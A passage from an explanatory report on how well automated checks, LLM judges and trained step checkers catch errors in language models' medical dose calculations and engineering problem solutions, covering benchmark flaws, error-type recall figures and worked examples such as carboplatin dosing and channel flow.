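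Even that check depends heavily on which model is the judge. For calculations that a model worked out in text, DeepSeek-R1 passed the arithmetic in 76.5% of the chains that had passed the earlier stages, GPT-4o-mini in 87.0% and GPT-4.1 in 96.4%. Part of the spread may arise because the judges had let different chains through earlier. But a hospital could see about one failure in four or one in 28, depending on the judge it chose, and would have no reference for checking which was closer to the truth. A calculator program would settle most of these disputes with less computation.

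A hospital could match the test conditions most closely at the formula stage, because published formulas are available to everyone. Someone still has to know which formula applies, and the library entry has to include limits such as the carboplatin cap, which the drug's label omits from its dosing section.

The judge's instructions leave another gap because they require it to accept any variant of a reference formula, such as the version for men or the version for women. A chain could correctly identify the patient as female but use the male version of Cockcroft–Gault (without the factor of 0.85), make no arithmetic errors and arrive at a clearance 18% too high. It could pass the checks on formula, values and arithmetic, because each is acceptable by itself, and only the comparison with the reference answer would catch the mistake.

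A hospital has the patient's record but no annotated list of the values the model should have extracted from it. Someone would have to reread the record to make that list, which is much of the work in a pharmacist's double check.

### Exact arithmetic and the errors before it

Models make many of their arithmetic errors because they calculate in text, and this is easy to fix. Wang and colleagues built a system called MedRaC that makes two changes without retraining the model. It retrieves the relevant formula from a library and puts it in the prompt, and it has the model write Python code, which a computer then runs. They counted errors for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with each change alone and with both:

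| Type of error | Model alone | Code only | Retrieval only | Both | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 | −82.6% |
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 | −77.5% |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 | −59.3% |
| Missing variable | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 | −57.5% |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 | −26.9% |
| Wrong value extracted | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 | −21.3% |

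These counts come from an LLM judge that was only moderately good at naming error types, so small differences mean little. Even so, code clearly removed most arithmetic errors and retrieval removed most formula errors, while errors from misreading notes remained common.

Python works with whatever values it receives. If a model picks yesterday's creatinine instead of today's, the code accurately calculates yesterday's clearance. If a note describes "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) and the model records no ascites, the code adds the points without error, but the total is wrong. Exact computation can even make a bad input harder to notice, because the line that uses it has no visible mistake.

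With code alone, wrong extractions rose from 301 to 416 and missing variables from 308 to 430. A model that goes straight to writing code may spend less effort reading the note, though the counts can't confirm this.

Accuracy depended more on the formula than on the arithmetic. MedRaC scored 64.7% with both retrieval and code, 53.1% without code, and 25.6% without retrieval. A wrong formula was the first error in 21% of its failures with retrieval and 72% without.

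Retrieval helped less where the rule requires clinical judgement. On scoring rules, GPT-4o got 51.0% right with MedRaC and 62.2% when given one worked example from the same calculator instead. A formula lists which findings earn points, while a worked example also shows how to recognise them in a note.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Three of the four stages rely on references, and many of MedCalc-Bench's references are wrong. Wang and colleagues removed 108 cases, about a tenth of the total, after a review by two clinicians. Some of the faults were errors between steps that a checker is supposed to catch. Questions on the corrected QT interval, a measure of heart rhythm, specified seconds, but the reference answers were in milliseconds. A risk score for blood clots gave every woman a point that the validated rule gives only for pregnancy and a few related conditions. In more than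 forty cases with negative answers, the benchmark swapped the upper and lower limits, so no answer could pass.

They left most of the other references unchanged. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the whole test set and found more problems. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to extract the values behind each reference answer and scripts to compute the result. In one case GPT-4 apparently mistook a hemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for the patient's albumin, a physiologically impossible albumin level. The note contained no albumin value, so the right response was to decline to calculate.

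For the audit, five runs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated every answer with web search and code, without seeing the original. Ye and colleagues generally kept a new answer only if at least four runs agreed, which left 887 of the 1,047 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the runs agreed that the question had no valid answer. Together, these cases make at least 27% of the test set doubtful.

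The physicians' answers are more convincing evidence than the five model runs, which can share the same misreading because they come from one model. Three physicians divided up 50 of the most contested cases and worked out the answers without seeing the original or recalculated ones. The recalculated answers matched theirs in 37 cases and the originals in 10. So when the recalculation and the original differed, the original was usually wrong. The 80% error rate among these originals can't be applied to the whole set, because the 50 cases were chosen for disagreement.

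The doubtful references affect the four-stage grading too. Even if all 108 removed cases were among the 286 doubtful ones, 178 doubtful references would remain among the 940 cases that Wang and colleagues graded. The grading could then fail a flawless chain about one time in five, and some of GPT-4o's recorded failures were probably errors in the benchmark.

Wrong reference answers also harm training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the physicians' 50 cases, the first copy averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The gap narrowed to 8.7 points on all 887 cases. A step checker trained on similarly flawed final answers would presumably learn the same errors, and its scores would then seem to confirm them.

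Some questions have no single right answer. Many patient notes cover weeks or months, and the question doesn't specify which day's score the model should calculate.

### Validated tools in 2026

Newer systems do far better than GPT-4o did, especially when graded against corrected reference answers. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models that could use web search and code. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, which understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

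In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) split the work between two models. GPT-5.5 looks up the rule for each calculator and writes a Python function for it. The system tries the function on eight solved examples and sends any failures back for repair, for up to four rounds. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B then reads each patient note and fills in the fields the function needs. The final answer was right in 86.73% of the 1,100 test cases in MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench.

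Zhong and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an ordinary Python interpreter had already reached 86.24% in another group's test. The division of labour may therefore not add much accuracy, but it does make failures easier to trace. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 started with a wrongly extracted field and 66 with the Python function.

The extraction model got 97.47% of fields right, but one wrong field can change the answer. One patient took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but the model failed to infer that he had high cholesterol, so his heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. A checker that looked only at the scoring would have found no error, because the points for the recorded risk factors were correct.

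Given correct inputs, the functions returned the right answer in 94.91% of cases, so they were less reliable than their name suggests. Without the lookup and repair stages, GPT-5.5's functions were right in only 74.45% of cases.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LABFACTORY*, report the highest figure. They had Claude Opus 5 build a complete solver, with all 55 calculators as executable rules, and ran it on 1,100 notes. An LLM judge that could see the reference answers accepted 94.45% of the results, while a strict text comparison accepted 87.55%. The difference is 76 notes, and many of those answers may be right but formatted differently, though the records don't identify which model was the judge. Even if the judge was always correct, the solver gave a wrong answer for one note in 18. Wu and colleagues also selected this result and nine others for beating a preset target, so it isn't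 a typical outcome.

Wu and colleagues' solver rereads the note before calculating if a unit or value looks implausible. This check is of more interest for certification than the solver's score because it needs no reference answer and acts on the inputs, where many of the remaining errors are. They measured only the solver as a whole, so it is unclear how many errors the check caught. It can't catch mistakes that look plausible, such as using yesterday's creatinine.

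### Choosing the calculator and finding the inputs

Each question in MedCalc-Bench names the calculator and includes the patient note. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the task more like hospital work. Its 118 scenarios contain vague requests, such as to assess the risk of a patient with chest pain. The model has to decide which calculators the case needs, write its own queries to a database of patient records, and work through several calculations that depend on each other. It can also search the web and run Python.

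Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall among the 23 models tested, though newer models have since replaced it. On average, it selected 66.66% of the required calculators and found 71.08% of the required inputs, but only 33.92% of its numerical results were correct. Part of this drop occurs because a calculation needs all of its inputs. If a calculator needs six inputs and a model finds each one 71% of the time, it will find all six only 13% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

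Zhu and colleagues also blame the models' limited use of tools. GPT-5 ran Python about once every 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 ran it almost four times per task but searched the web for reference material in fewer than one task in ten, so it mostly relied on remembered rules.

More tool use is not enough, however. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, CalcMate-4B, to use tools heavily. It ran Python more than seven times per task, searched more than eight times, and found 71.06% of the inputs, nearly the same share as Claude Opus 4.5. Only 15.02% of its numerical results were correct, up from 3.08% for the model it was built on but less than half of Claude's figure.

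The carboplatin chain was missing one line, but in these tasks a model can leave out a whole calculation. It can work out one risk score perfectly and never calculate another that the case requires. Zhu and colleagues could detect this because they had a list of the right calculators for each scenario, which a step checker in a hospital would not have.

### Drug doses

Dose calculations make up a small part of this evidence. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown by specialty, clinical pharmacology accounts for 40 of the 940 cases. Plain reasoning produced correct answers in 2 of them, one worked example in 22, and MedRaC in 26. MedRaC's lead over the worked example is too small to mean much with 40 cases, and MedRaC still got more than a third of them wrong.

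One function tested by Zhong and colleagues converts a dose of one steroid into an equivalent dose of another. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. It converted 162.935 mg to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, when the reference answer was 6.029 mg. The result was 19% too low, even though the model had extracted the drug and dose correctly and the multiplication was right. The function would repeat this mistake for every patient on oral hydrocortisone, whereas a language model might make it only once.

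The eight solved examples had not led to this fault being fixed. Zhong and colleagues drew them at random and acknowledge that they may not cover every branch of a rule. Rare branches are easy to miss this way. Suppose someone built a carboplatin function with the same method, and one patient in twenty had an estimated clearance above 125 mL/min. The chance that eight random examples include no such patient is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so a function without the cap would usually pass.

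Reference answers for doses can also go out of date. Doctors compare opioids by converting doses to an equivalent amount of morphine. Ye and colleagues point out that older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at higher doses. A methadone dose of 80 mg a day converts to 960 mg of morphine under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. Some state guidance still reflects the older rule. A checker that used one factor as its reference would reject a chain that used the other, even though neither chain would contain a visible error.

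The benchmark gives the model a lot of help with kidney function, which affects many doses. Its Cockcroft–Gault questions specify when to use the patient's actual body weight, an ideal weight based on height, or an adjusted weight in between. If the 100 kg man in the carboplatin example were 175 cm tall, following that instruction alone would lower his estimated clearance from 255 to about 210 mL/min. A doctor who just asks for a dose leaves the choice of weight to the model. Because the test supplies the instruction, its scores can't measure how often a model would overlook that choice.

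## A step checker trained on medical reasoning

None of the graders in the MedCalc-Bench studies were trained step checkers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench*, which tests whether checkers can find errors in medical reasoning, and trained their own checker on similar material. (This is a different Wu from the lead author of *LABFACTORY*.) The questions are general medical ones, such as which diagnosis fits a case, rather than dose calculations. But some of the errors resemble the missing carboplatin cap. One example would be recommending a scan with contrast dye without mentioning the patient's kidney function.

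The test has 6,500 questions, each with one correct chain and one corrupted chain, and a label for each of the 113,910 steps. Wu and colleagues have revised many of their figures since the first version from April 2026.

### How the errors get into the chains

The questions come from seven existing collections, one of which includes reasoning written by experts. For the other six, Wu and colleagues had language models write solutions and kept the first one that reached the right answer. They marked how much harm a mistake in each step could do and which later steps depend on that step. A language model then rewrote each chain of reasoning to contain one to three of 14 types of error.

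The instructions for each type include worked examples. In one, a 45-year-old woman with a suspected blood clot in the lung needs a CT scan with contrast dye, which can damage the kidneys. Her last creatinine measurement is three months old. The correct chain includes ordering a new measurement and asking about past reactions to contrast. In the corrupted chain, both steps are missing, and the scan goes ahead on the grounds that contrast is safe because she has no known allergies. Under the instructions, the model must make the omission look natural and not draw attention to it.

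A program then compared the two versions and labeled the changed lines as erroneous steps. An omission is therefore labeled at the lines it changes, and the test can include only omissions that change another line. Removing the cap from the 30-year-old's carboplatin chain changes the dose line from 750 to 1,400 mg, so that line gets the label. But if the cap is removed from the chain of the 70-year-old with a clearance of 68 mL/min, no other line changes, and the program would discard the chain as unaltered.

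Next, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the material. For each record, one physician judged the original reasoning and the error labels, and a second checked that work. The second physicians corrected 17.1% of the records. The review found mistakes in 12.2% of the supposedly correct chains, and more often in those written by experts (17.7%) than in those written by models (5.3%).

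Physicians don't always agree on what counts as an error. Two who independently labelled the same 1,000 corrupted chains agreed on 84.7% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. Some of a checker's departures from the final labels may therefore be defensible.

Three language models also voted on the physicians' corrections, and Wu and colleagues dropped the cases in which the models rejected a correction (1,600 of 14,981). Cases on which doctors and models disagree are probably harder than average, so dropping them may have made the test somewhat too easy.

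### The trained checker against general models

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on another 6,870 questions prepared in the same way. The trained model gives each step a probability of being correct, and a step below 0.5 counts as flagged. The test's labels continue after the first error, so it also measures whether a checker finds later errors.

The benchmark's overall score averages two F1 values, one for finding erroneous steps and one for recognising correct steps. Each combines precision and recall in the usual way, unlike the F1 that Zheng and colleagues used. All figures in the table come from the corrupted chains.

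| | Overall score | Erroneous steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | First error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 83.4% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% | 89.9% |

The trained checker has the highest score but flags the fewest erroneous steps in this table. It leads because it accepts correct steps, while GPT-5.4 rejects about a quarter of them. The trained checker raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of the clean chains.

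GPT-5.4, the general model, may detect the most dangerous errors better than the trained checker. In chains that contain a missed safety check, GPT-5.4 flagged 86.0% of all erroneous steps, while the trained checker flagged 71.4%. A hospital with enough staff to review many false alarms might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4.

The comparison somewhat favors the trained checker, because it was trained on thousands of errors planted by the same method. The answer format may also have affected GPT-5.4's score. It scored 80.6 when it gave each step a numerical rating instead of a plus or minus, though on only 800 of the questions.

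Yun and colleagues released Med-PRM, an earlier medical checker, in 2025. A language model produced its training labels by judging each step using retrieved medical documents. Med-PRM flags 60.1% of correct steps, so its high recall is of little use here. Wu and colleagues ran it with their own input format and a threshold of 0.5, which may not suit it.

The trained checker was much better at finding the first error in a chain than at finding later ones. Its recall was 92.3% for first errors and 75.7% for all errors. Corrupted chains have 3.3 erroneous steps on average, so this implies a recall of slightly under 70% for later errors. A checker also has several chances to flag a chain with several errors, but it might have only one in the carboplatin chain.

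Recall was also lower for chains written by models (69.1%) than for chains based on experts' reasoning (81.3%). Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that their checker doesn't simply recognise tampered machine text. But a hospital would use a step checker on chains written by a model, so the lower figure is more relevant.

Checkers with nearly equal scores can also behave differently. A smaller version, trained on Qwen3-4B, scored 86.4 and flagged 83.0% of erroneous steps, but it raised false alarms on 6.0% of clean chains, three times the larger version's rate.

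### Wrong numbers and missing checks

Recall for the trained checker varied enormously between types of error:

| Planted error | Erroneous steps in the test | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation, unit or dose | 904 | 97.5% |
| One of several valid options presented as the only one | 691 | 96.8% |
| Misled by irrelevant or false details in the case | 1,034 | 95.5% |
| Unnecessary test or step | 2,880 | 94.6% |
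| Circular reasoning | 1,044 | 91.5% |
| Invented finding | 3,888 | 86.4% |
| Confident contradiction of the case description | 1,411 | 86.3% |
| Too few diagnoses considered | 2,135 | 84.9% |
| Knowledge that applies to other patients or settings | 1,264 | 81.0% |
| Wrong timing or sequence | 1,882 | 73.6% |
| Contradiction of another step | 1,764 | 71.3% |
| Missed safety check | 1,900 | 68.8% |
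| Contradiction of medical evidence | 7,248 | 67.2% |
| Missed prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4% |

The checker failed to catch one in 40 quantitative errors but nearly half of the missed prerequisites. More training questions contained a missed prerequisite (1,107) than a quantitative error (867), so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

Some errors are visible in the text without medical training. In one corrupted chain, a bone lesion of 3.5 mm becomes 3.5 cm and then 35 mm, and the larger size becomes an argument for a different tumour. The line "Proceed directly with the scan" is harder to flag because it would be sensible for many patients. A checker has to know that contrast can harm the kidneys, see in the question that the creatinine value is three months old, and notice that the chain doesn't include a new test.

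The trained checker seems to make little use of the question. Wu and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one of similar length, kept the reasoning chains unchanged, and found that 96.7% of the verdicts stayed the same. Even for steps with a missed safety check, 92.7% of verdicts stayed the same. The original labels no longer apply after the swap, so this test measures only how much the verdicts depend on the question. The result is still worrying for medical use, because whether a check is necessary often depends on the patient. It also suggests that the checker would usually accept a sound chain attached to the wrong patient's case.

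The checker may partly have learned to recognise how planted errors are worded. Wu and colleagues trained a simple program on word frequencies and gave it single steps, without the question or the neighbouring steps. Given one erroneous and one correct step, it would rate the erroneous one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors can therefore be detected from their wording alone, though this doesn't prove that the checker relies on wording.

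Omission explains only part of the low recall. The checker flagged 84.9% of the steps that considered too few diagnoses, which is also a kind of omission. It did much worse with contradictions of medical evidence, even though these are stated in the chain. It missed about 2,400 of them, compared with about 520 missed prerequisites. Detecting the three error types with the lowest recall often requires a medical fact that appears in neither the chain nor the question. By contrast, a chain that considers only one diagnosis can look incomplete even to a reader who doesn't know which others it should include.

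The 97.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to dosing errors in general. Wu and colleagues define quantitative errors broadly, including failures to adjust a dose for kidney function, so a missing carboplatin cap could count as one. It could equally count as a missed safety check or a missed prerequisite, and it resembles these more closely because the arithmetic is correct.

### What more examples gain and cost

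Training a checker on more examples of a particular error helps it catch that error. Wu and colleagues tested this by training pairs of checkers on equal numbers of questions. They removed every question with a missed prerequisite from one checker's training data, and the same number of otherwise similar questions from the other's. They repeated this for other error types, including missed safety checks.

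| Examples kept in training | Change in recall for that error | Change in share of clean chains with a false alarm | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed prerequisites | +7.4 points | +1.3 points | −0.01 |
| Missed safety checks | +20.2 points | +1.6 points | +0.57 |

Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common the error is. If five chains in a thousand missed a safety check, the additional examples would help the checker catch about one more of them but would also cause about 16 more false alarms. That is probably worthwhile when the dose could be fatal. But a developer who looked only at the overall score would hardly notice the improvement for safety checks and would see none for prerequisites.

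The physicians' review also improved the checker. Without it, average recall over three training runs fell from 76.7% to 70.1%, and the share of clean chains with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

### Mathematical checkers on medical chains

Training a checker on mathematics is a poor substitute for training it on medicine. The best mathematical checker that Wu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, found 31.7% of the erroneous medical steps. The one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K found only 4.7%, because it accepted nearly every step. The two had scored 73.1 and 56.4 on ProcessBench under the same setup, so their scores on that test of mathematical errors were little guide to how badly they would do in medicine.

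In the other direction, the medical checker scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, although it was not trained on labelled mathematical steps. Wu and colleagues conclude that medical checkers transfer to mathematics better than mathematical checkers transfer to medicine. The overall scores support this, but the medical checker flagged only 24.7% of the erroneous steps in PRMBench, from Song and colleagues.

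The checker was weakest there at detecting redundant steps, scoring 52.8 when guessing gives 50. In medical chains it had flagged 94.6% of redundant steps. It may therefore have learned to recognise unnecessary medical tests rather than redundant steps in general.

Transfer also depends on the underlying model. A version trained on Llama 3.1 8B had the highest medical score of the three versions, 87.2, but reached only 25.2 on ProcessBench.

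### Choosing among answers

Wu and colleagues also used the checker to answer multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections. Three models wrote 64 chains per question, and each chain received the score of its weakest step. Choosing the chain with the highest score gave worse results than majority voting in five of six comparisons. For one model, Meerkat-8B, accuracy on the US-style exam questions fell from 75.8% to 70.1%. But in Lightman and colleagues' mathematics experiments, choosing chains by a checker's scores clearly beat majority voting.

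The scores were slightly more useful as weights in the vote, where they improved on plain majority voting in all six comparisons, by 0.24 to 1.10 points. Only the largest gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The April version of the paper had reported gains of 3.2 to 6.7 points.

This experiment matters more than its small numbers suggest, because the chains contained the models' own mistakes. A checker that misses certain kinds of error is especially likely to go wrong when it chooses among many candidates. If several of the 64 chains skip a prerequisite but are otherwise correct, the checker may give them its highest scores. A majority vote would give each of those chains no more weight than any other. The results fit this explanation, but Wu and colleagues didn't examine which errors the chosen chains contained.

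All the recall figures come from planted errors, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes may be distributed differently. They suggest testing on naturally occurring errors labelled by physicians. For dosing, the test would also need calculations, because the current questions come from general medical collections. The questions are also in English and text-only, so they don't include the laboratory tables that a hospital model would have to read.

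### Checkers made of fixed rules

A checker can work without learning from examples when experts have already written down the steps. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) used deterministic checks to train a model to assess risk of bias, meaning whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. Reviewers do this before they combine trials into an overall estimate of how well a treatment works. Guidelines define the criteria and how individual judgements lead to a final rating.

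Suppose a guideline lists two questions about a trial: whether chance alone decided which patients got the drug, and whether staff could foresee the next assignment. Suppose also that a trial counts as high-risk if staff could foresee the assignment. A model that answers yes to the second question but rates the risk as low has broken this rule, and a few lines of code can detect the error every time. The code can just as easily detect that the model skipped the second question, because the guideline lists it.

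Pronesti and colleagues use such checks during training to reward the model for its intermediate steps. The trained models achieved F1 scores up to 20% higher than the best existing models and 6.5% higher than models rewarded only for the final answer. Their individual decisions also agreed much better with their final ratings. These figures describe the model that does the assessment, so they can't be compared with a step checker's recall. But they suggest that fixed rules can be useful for training as well as inspection.

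The method needs a guideline precise enough to turn into code, one that specifies which questions to ask, which answers are possible, and what follows from each combination. Much of medicine isn't written that way, and the steps of a diagnosis from a case report can reasonably be taken in several orders. As with the medical calculators, even complete rules don't protect against wrong inputs. If a model misreads the trial report, every later step may still follow the rules perfectly.

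Dosing is in some ways better suited to fixed rules than diagnosis is. A carboplatin guideline could require one line stating whether the GFR is measured or estimated and another capping an estimated value at 125 mL/min. Once someone had written that rule, code could reject any chain without those lines, even one like the 70-year-old's, where the cap makes no difference.

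## Engineering problems with known intermediate values

Code can reject a carboplatin chain without the cap because somebody has listed the lines the chain needs. For textbook engineering problems, code can also calculate the correct value of every line. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) does this with 150 templates from chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short Python program that picks realistic numbers, writes a question around them, and computes the answer and every intermediate value. Every problem therefore comes with a complete reference solution, and the program can generate new problems as needed. The 2026 revision tested eleven models on 2,250 of these problems.

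### Checking the references first

A mistake in a template would recur in every problem generated from it, so Gull and colleagues checked the templates more thoroughly than MedCalc-Bench's creators had checked their reference answers. Three experts in each branch reviewed its 30 templates, solving one problem from each by hand before seeing the solution. Gull and colleagues hid four faulty templates among the others, and every expert rejected all four. All three experts in each branch had approved every template after six rounds of review and correction.

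Language models were less strict than the experts. After revisions, three models passed 147 of the 150 templates, but a majority of the experts then rejected 15 of those.

The hidden faults were wrong constants, unit conversions, signs and printed results, so they show that the experts notice wrong numbers. They are weaker evidence that the experts notice missing conditions, though the experts did find some. In the fifth round, one expert rejected a template because it involved compressing organic compounds at temperatures where they would decompose, even though all the hand calculations in that round had matched the reference values.

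### Three checks on a water channel

One of the civil engineering problems asks how much water flows through a rectangular channel. Suppose the channel is 4.8 m wide, the water is 1.35 m deep, the slope is 0.001 and the roughness coefficient is 0.013, a typical value for concrete. The reference solution would be:

area A = 4.8 × 1.35 = 6.48 m²

wetted perimeter P = 4.8 + 2 × 1.35 = 7.5 m

hydraulic radius R = A / P = 0.864 m

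discharge Q = (1 / 0.013) × A × R^(2/3) × √0.001 = 14.30 m³/s

The last line is Manning's equation, a standard formula for flow in open channels.

The first check compares the final answer with 14.30. It accepts a value within 0.2%, or within one unit of the last digit shown, so 14.2 passes but 14.20 doesn't. It also accepts a value that is off by a common conversion factor, such as 1,000, because a model might reasonably answer in litres per second. But the check ignores the unit written next to the number, so 14,300 m³/s would also pass. This seems to have little effect on the test results. When Gull and colleagues made the check account for written units and made several other changes, no model's score moved by more than 0.8 points.

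The second check counts an intermediate value as reached if a number within 0.5% of it appears anywhere in the solution. If a value is missing, an LLM judge decides whether the solution reached it in another form. A correct solution can still score low, because a valid shortcut can bypass some of the values. In one mechanical engineering problem, a model differentiated a formula symbolically, skipped two of the three expected values and got the right answer, but it received credit for only one of the three.

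The third check recomputes the arithmetic written in a solution. For example, it passes the line 0.864^(2/3) = 0.907 but would flag the line if the result were given as 0.917. This check needs no reference solution. When run on the reference solutions, it raised no false alarms on the 6,875 calculations it could read.

### Slips behind correct answers

The strongest models score close to the maximum for final answers, but the working they show differs a lot. The table shows five of the eleven models.

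| | Final-answer score | Templates with all 15 problems solved | Correct answers with a flagged calculation | Calculations checked per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 86.7% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 81.3% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51.3% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

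A model that shows more arithmetic has more chances to be flagged, which probably explains part of Qwen3-235B's 23.2% rate. But Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 show about the same amount of arithmetic and their rates differ by a factor of eight, so the amount shown can't be the whole explanation.

Experts reached a decision on 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 (90.5%) as real slips, but most of these slips are probably tiny. In a separate study with expert labels, Gull and colleagues let the check ignore discrepancies under 0.1%, and its recall for flawed steps behind correct answers fell from 42.7% to 10.7%. An error that small would make no practical difference to a channel. A solution can also contain a wrong line and still give the correct answer because many models calculate in separate reasoning text, which none of the checks cover, and then write up the solution.

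The second column matters more for certification than the flags do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got nearly every answer right, but for one template in ten it failed at least one of 15 versions of the problem. Testing only one version of each problem would usually miss this.

### Errors the checks miss

In the study with expert labels, three experts assessed every step of 300 solutions by five other models. They found 178 flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers, and 175 of these were calculation slips, which the arithmetic check is designed to find. The arithmetic check and an LLM judge, which examined every step the check hadn't flagged, together found 36% of the 178. The arithmetic check alone now finds 42.7%. The combined figure is lower because it relies on flags from an earlier run. The check can only recompute calculations it can read. A stricter setting raised its recall to 64.6%,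 but then only 58.1% of its flags were correct.

Trained step checkers did worse. Gull and colleagues ran three of them, including two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, on the same solutions with the default threshold of 0.5. In solutions with correct answers, only 24.6% of the best checker's flags were right. No threshold setting reached 80% on solutions held back for testing.

The labelled solutions contained almost no wrong rules behind correct answers, so Gull and colleagues planted some. They took 60 clean solutions and misstated one rule, formula or criterion in each without changing a digit. For a channel with the same area and perimeter as the one above, the line

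R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m

became

R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m

The deterministic checks flagged none of the 60. The arithmetic check skips symbols and recomputes 6.48 / 7.5, which is indeed 0.864. The intermediate values and the answer all match.

Four LLM judges did better but still missed most of the misstated rules. They also checked 60 solutions in which an intermediate value had one wrong digit.

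| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Wrong digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the judges wrongly flagged the original versions of these steps. Their prompt included the reference solution, so they could have compared R = P / A directly with the correct rule. Without a reference, they would probably catch even fewer errors.

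Misstating a rule can cause errors later even when the answer is right, because an engineer could copy R = P / A into a spreadsheet and use it for other channels. For the channel above, that formula actually gives 1.157, which would raise the calculated discharge from 14.3 to 17.4 m³/s. For a small drain 0.6 m wide with 0.3 m of water, the calculated discharge would be more than twelve times too high.

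A check of units would catch this mistake, because a perimeter divided by an area isn't a length, but it wouldn't catch every wrong rule. One faulty template the experts reviewed calculated the effective stress in soil by adding water pressure to the total stress, when it should have subtracted it. Both formulas have the same units, but the wrong one makes the soil look stronger than it is.

### What disappears without a reference

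Besides missing misstated rules, comparing values doesn't check the order of the steps or whether each step uses the previous result. Suppose a model correctly finds R = 0.864 but copies it into the next line as 0.684. The correct value is still in the text, so the intermediate check counts it as reached, and 0.684^(2/3) = 0.776 is correct arithmetic. Only the final answer, 12.2 instead of 14.3 m³/s, would reveal the mistake.

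The table applies EngTrace's three checks to five possible faults in the channel problem.

| Fault | Final answer | Area, perimeter and radius | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.864^(2/3) = 0.917 | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 0.864 copied as 0.684 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| R = P / A = 7.5 / 6.48 = 1.157 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
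| Answer given as 14,300 m³/s | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An engineer designing a new channel has no reference solution, so they can use only the checks in the arithmetic column, which detect only the first fault. The miscopied value and the inverted formula would go undetected, although both change the answer. These errors occur between steps, as in the carboplatin calculation, which gives a GFR of 125 and then uses 255.

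The engineer could write a template for the problem, but the template would itself compute the discharge. Templates are therefore more useful for testing a model before use than for checking its individual answers, and these tests cover only problems that somebody has already solved in full.

### The right algebra for the wrong speed

Experts who read 137 wrong answers to EngTrace's problems attributed most of them to calculation slips. This may be because the test uses standard textbook problems, and some of its questions state the formula. Choosing the formula was a larger problem than calculation slips in *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026), a more specialised test. Its 420 calculations concern the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. An LLM judge compared each solution with a reference and gave separate marks for eight qualities,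 such as the choice of formula, consistent units and stated assumptions.

For each of the six models compared, between 9.5% and 14.3% of solutions combined a good answer with poor reasoning. A good answer can be off by up to 10%, and poor reasoning means a weighted score below 70 out of 100. A solution with no marks for presentation, interpretation or stated assumptions could still score 75, so one that scored below 70 must have lost marks for something more basic, such as its formula, inputs, units or arithmetic.

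One task was to prove that, at very high speeds, the suitably scaled pressure on a vehicle stops depending on its Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound). GPT-5.2 reached that conclusion with correct algebra but started from a theory valid only up to about Mach 3. The judge gave it no marks for the choice of formula and 20 out of 100 overall. The proof would have passed a check of its conclusion alone. The mistake is similar to using the Cockcroft–Gault formula outside its valid range.

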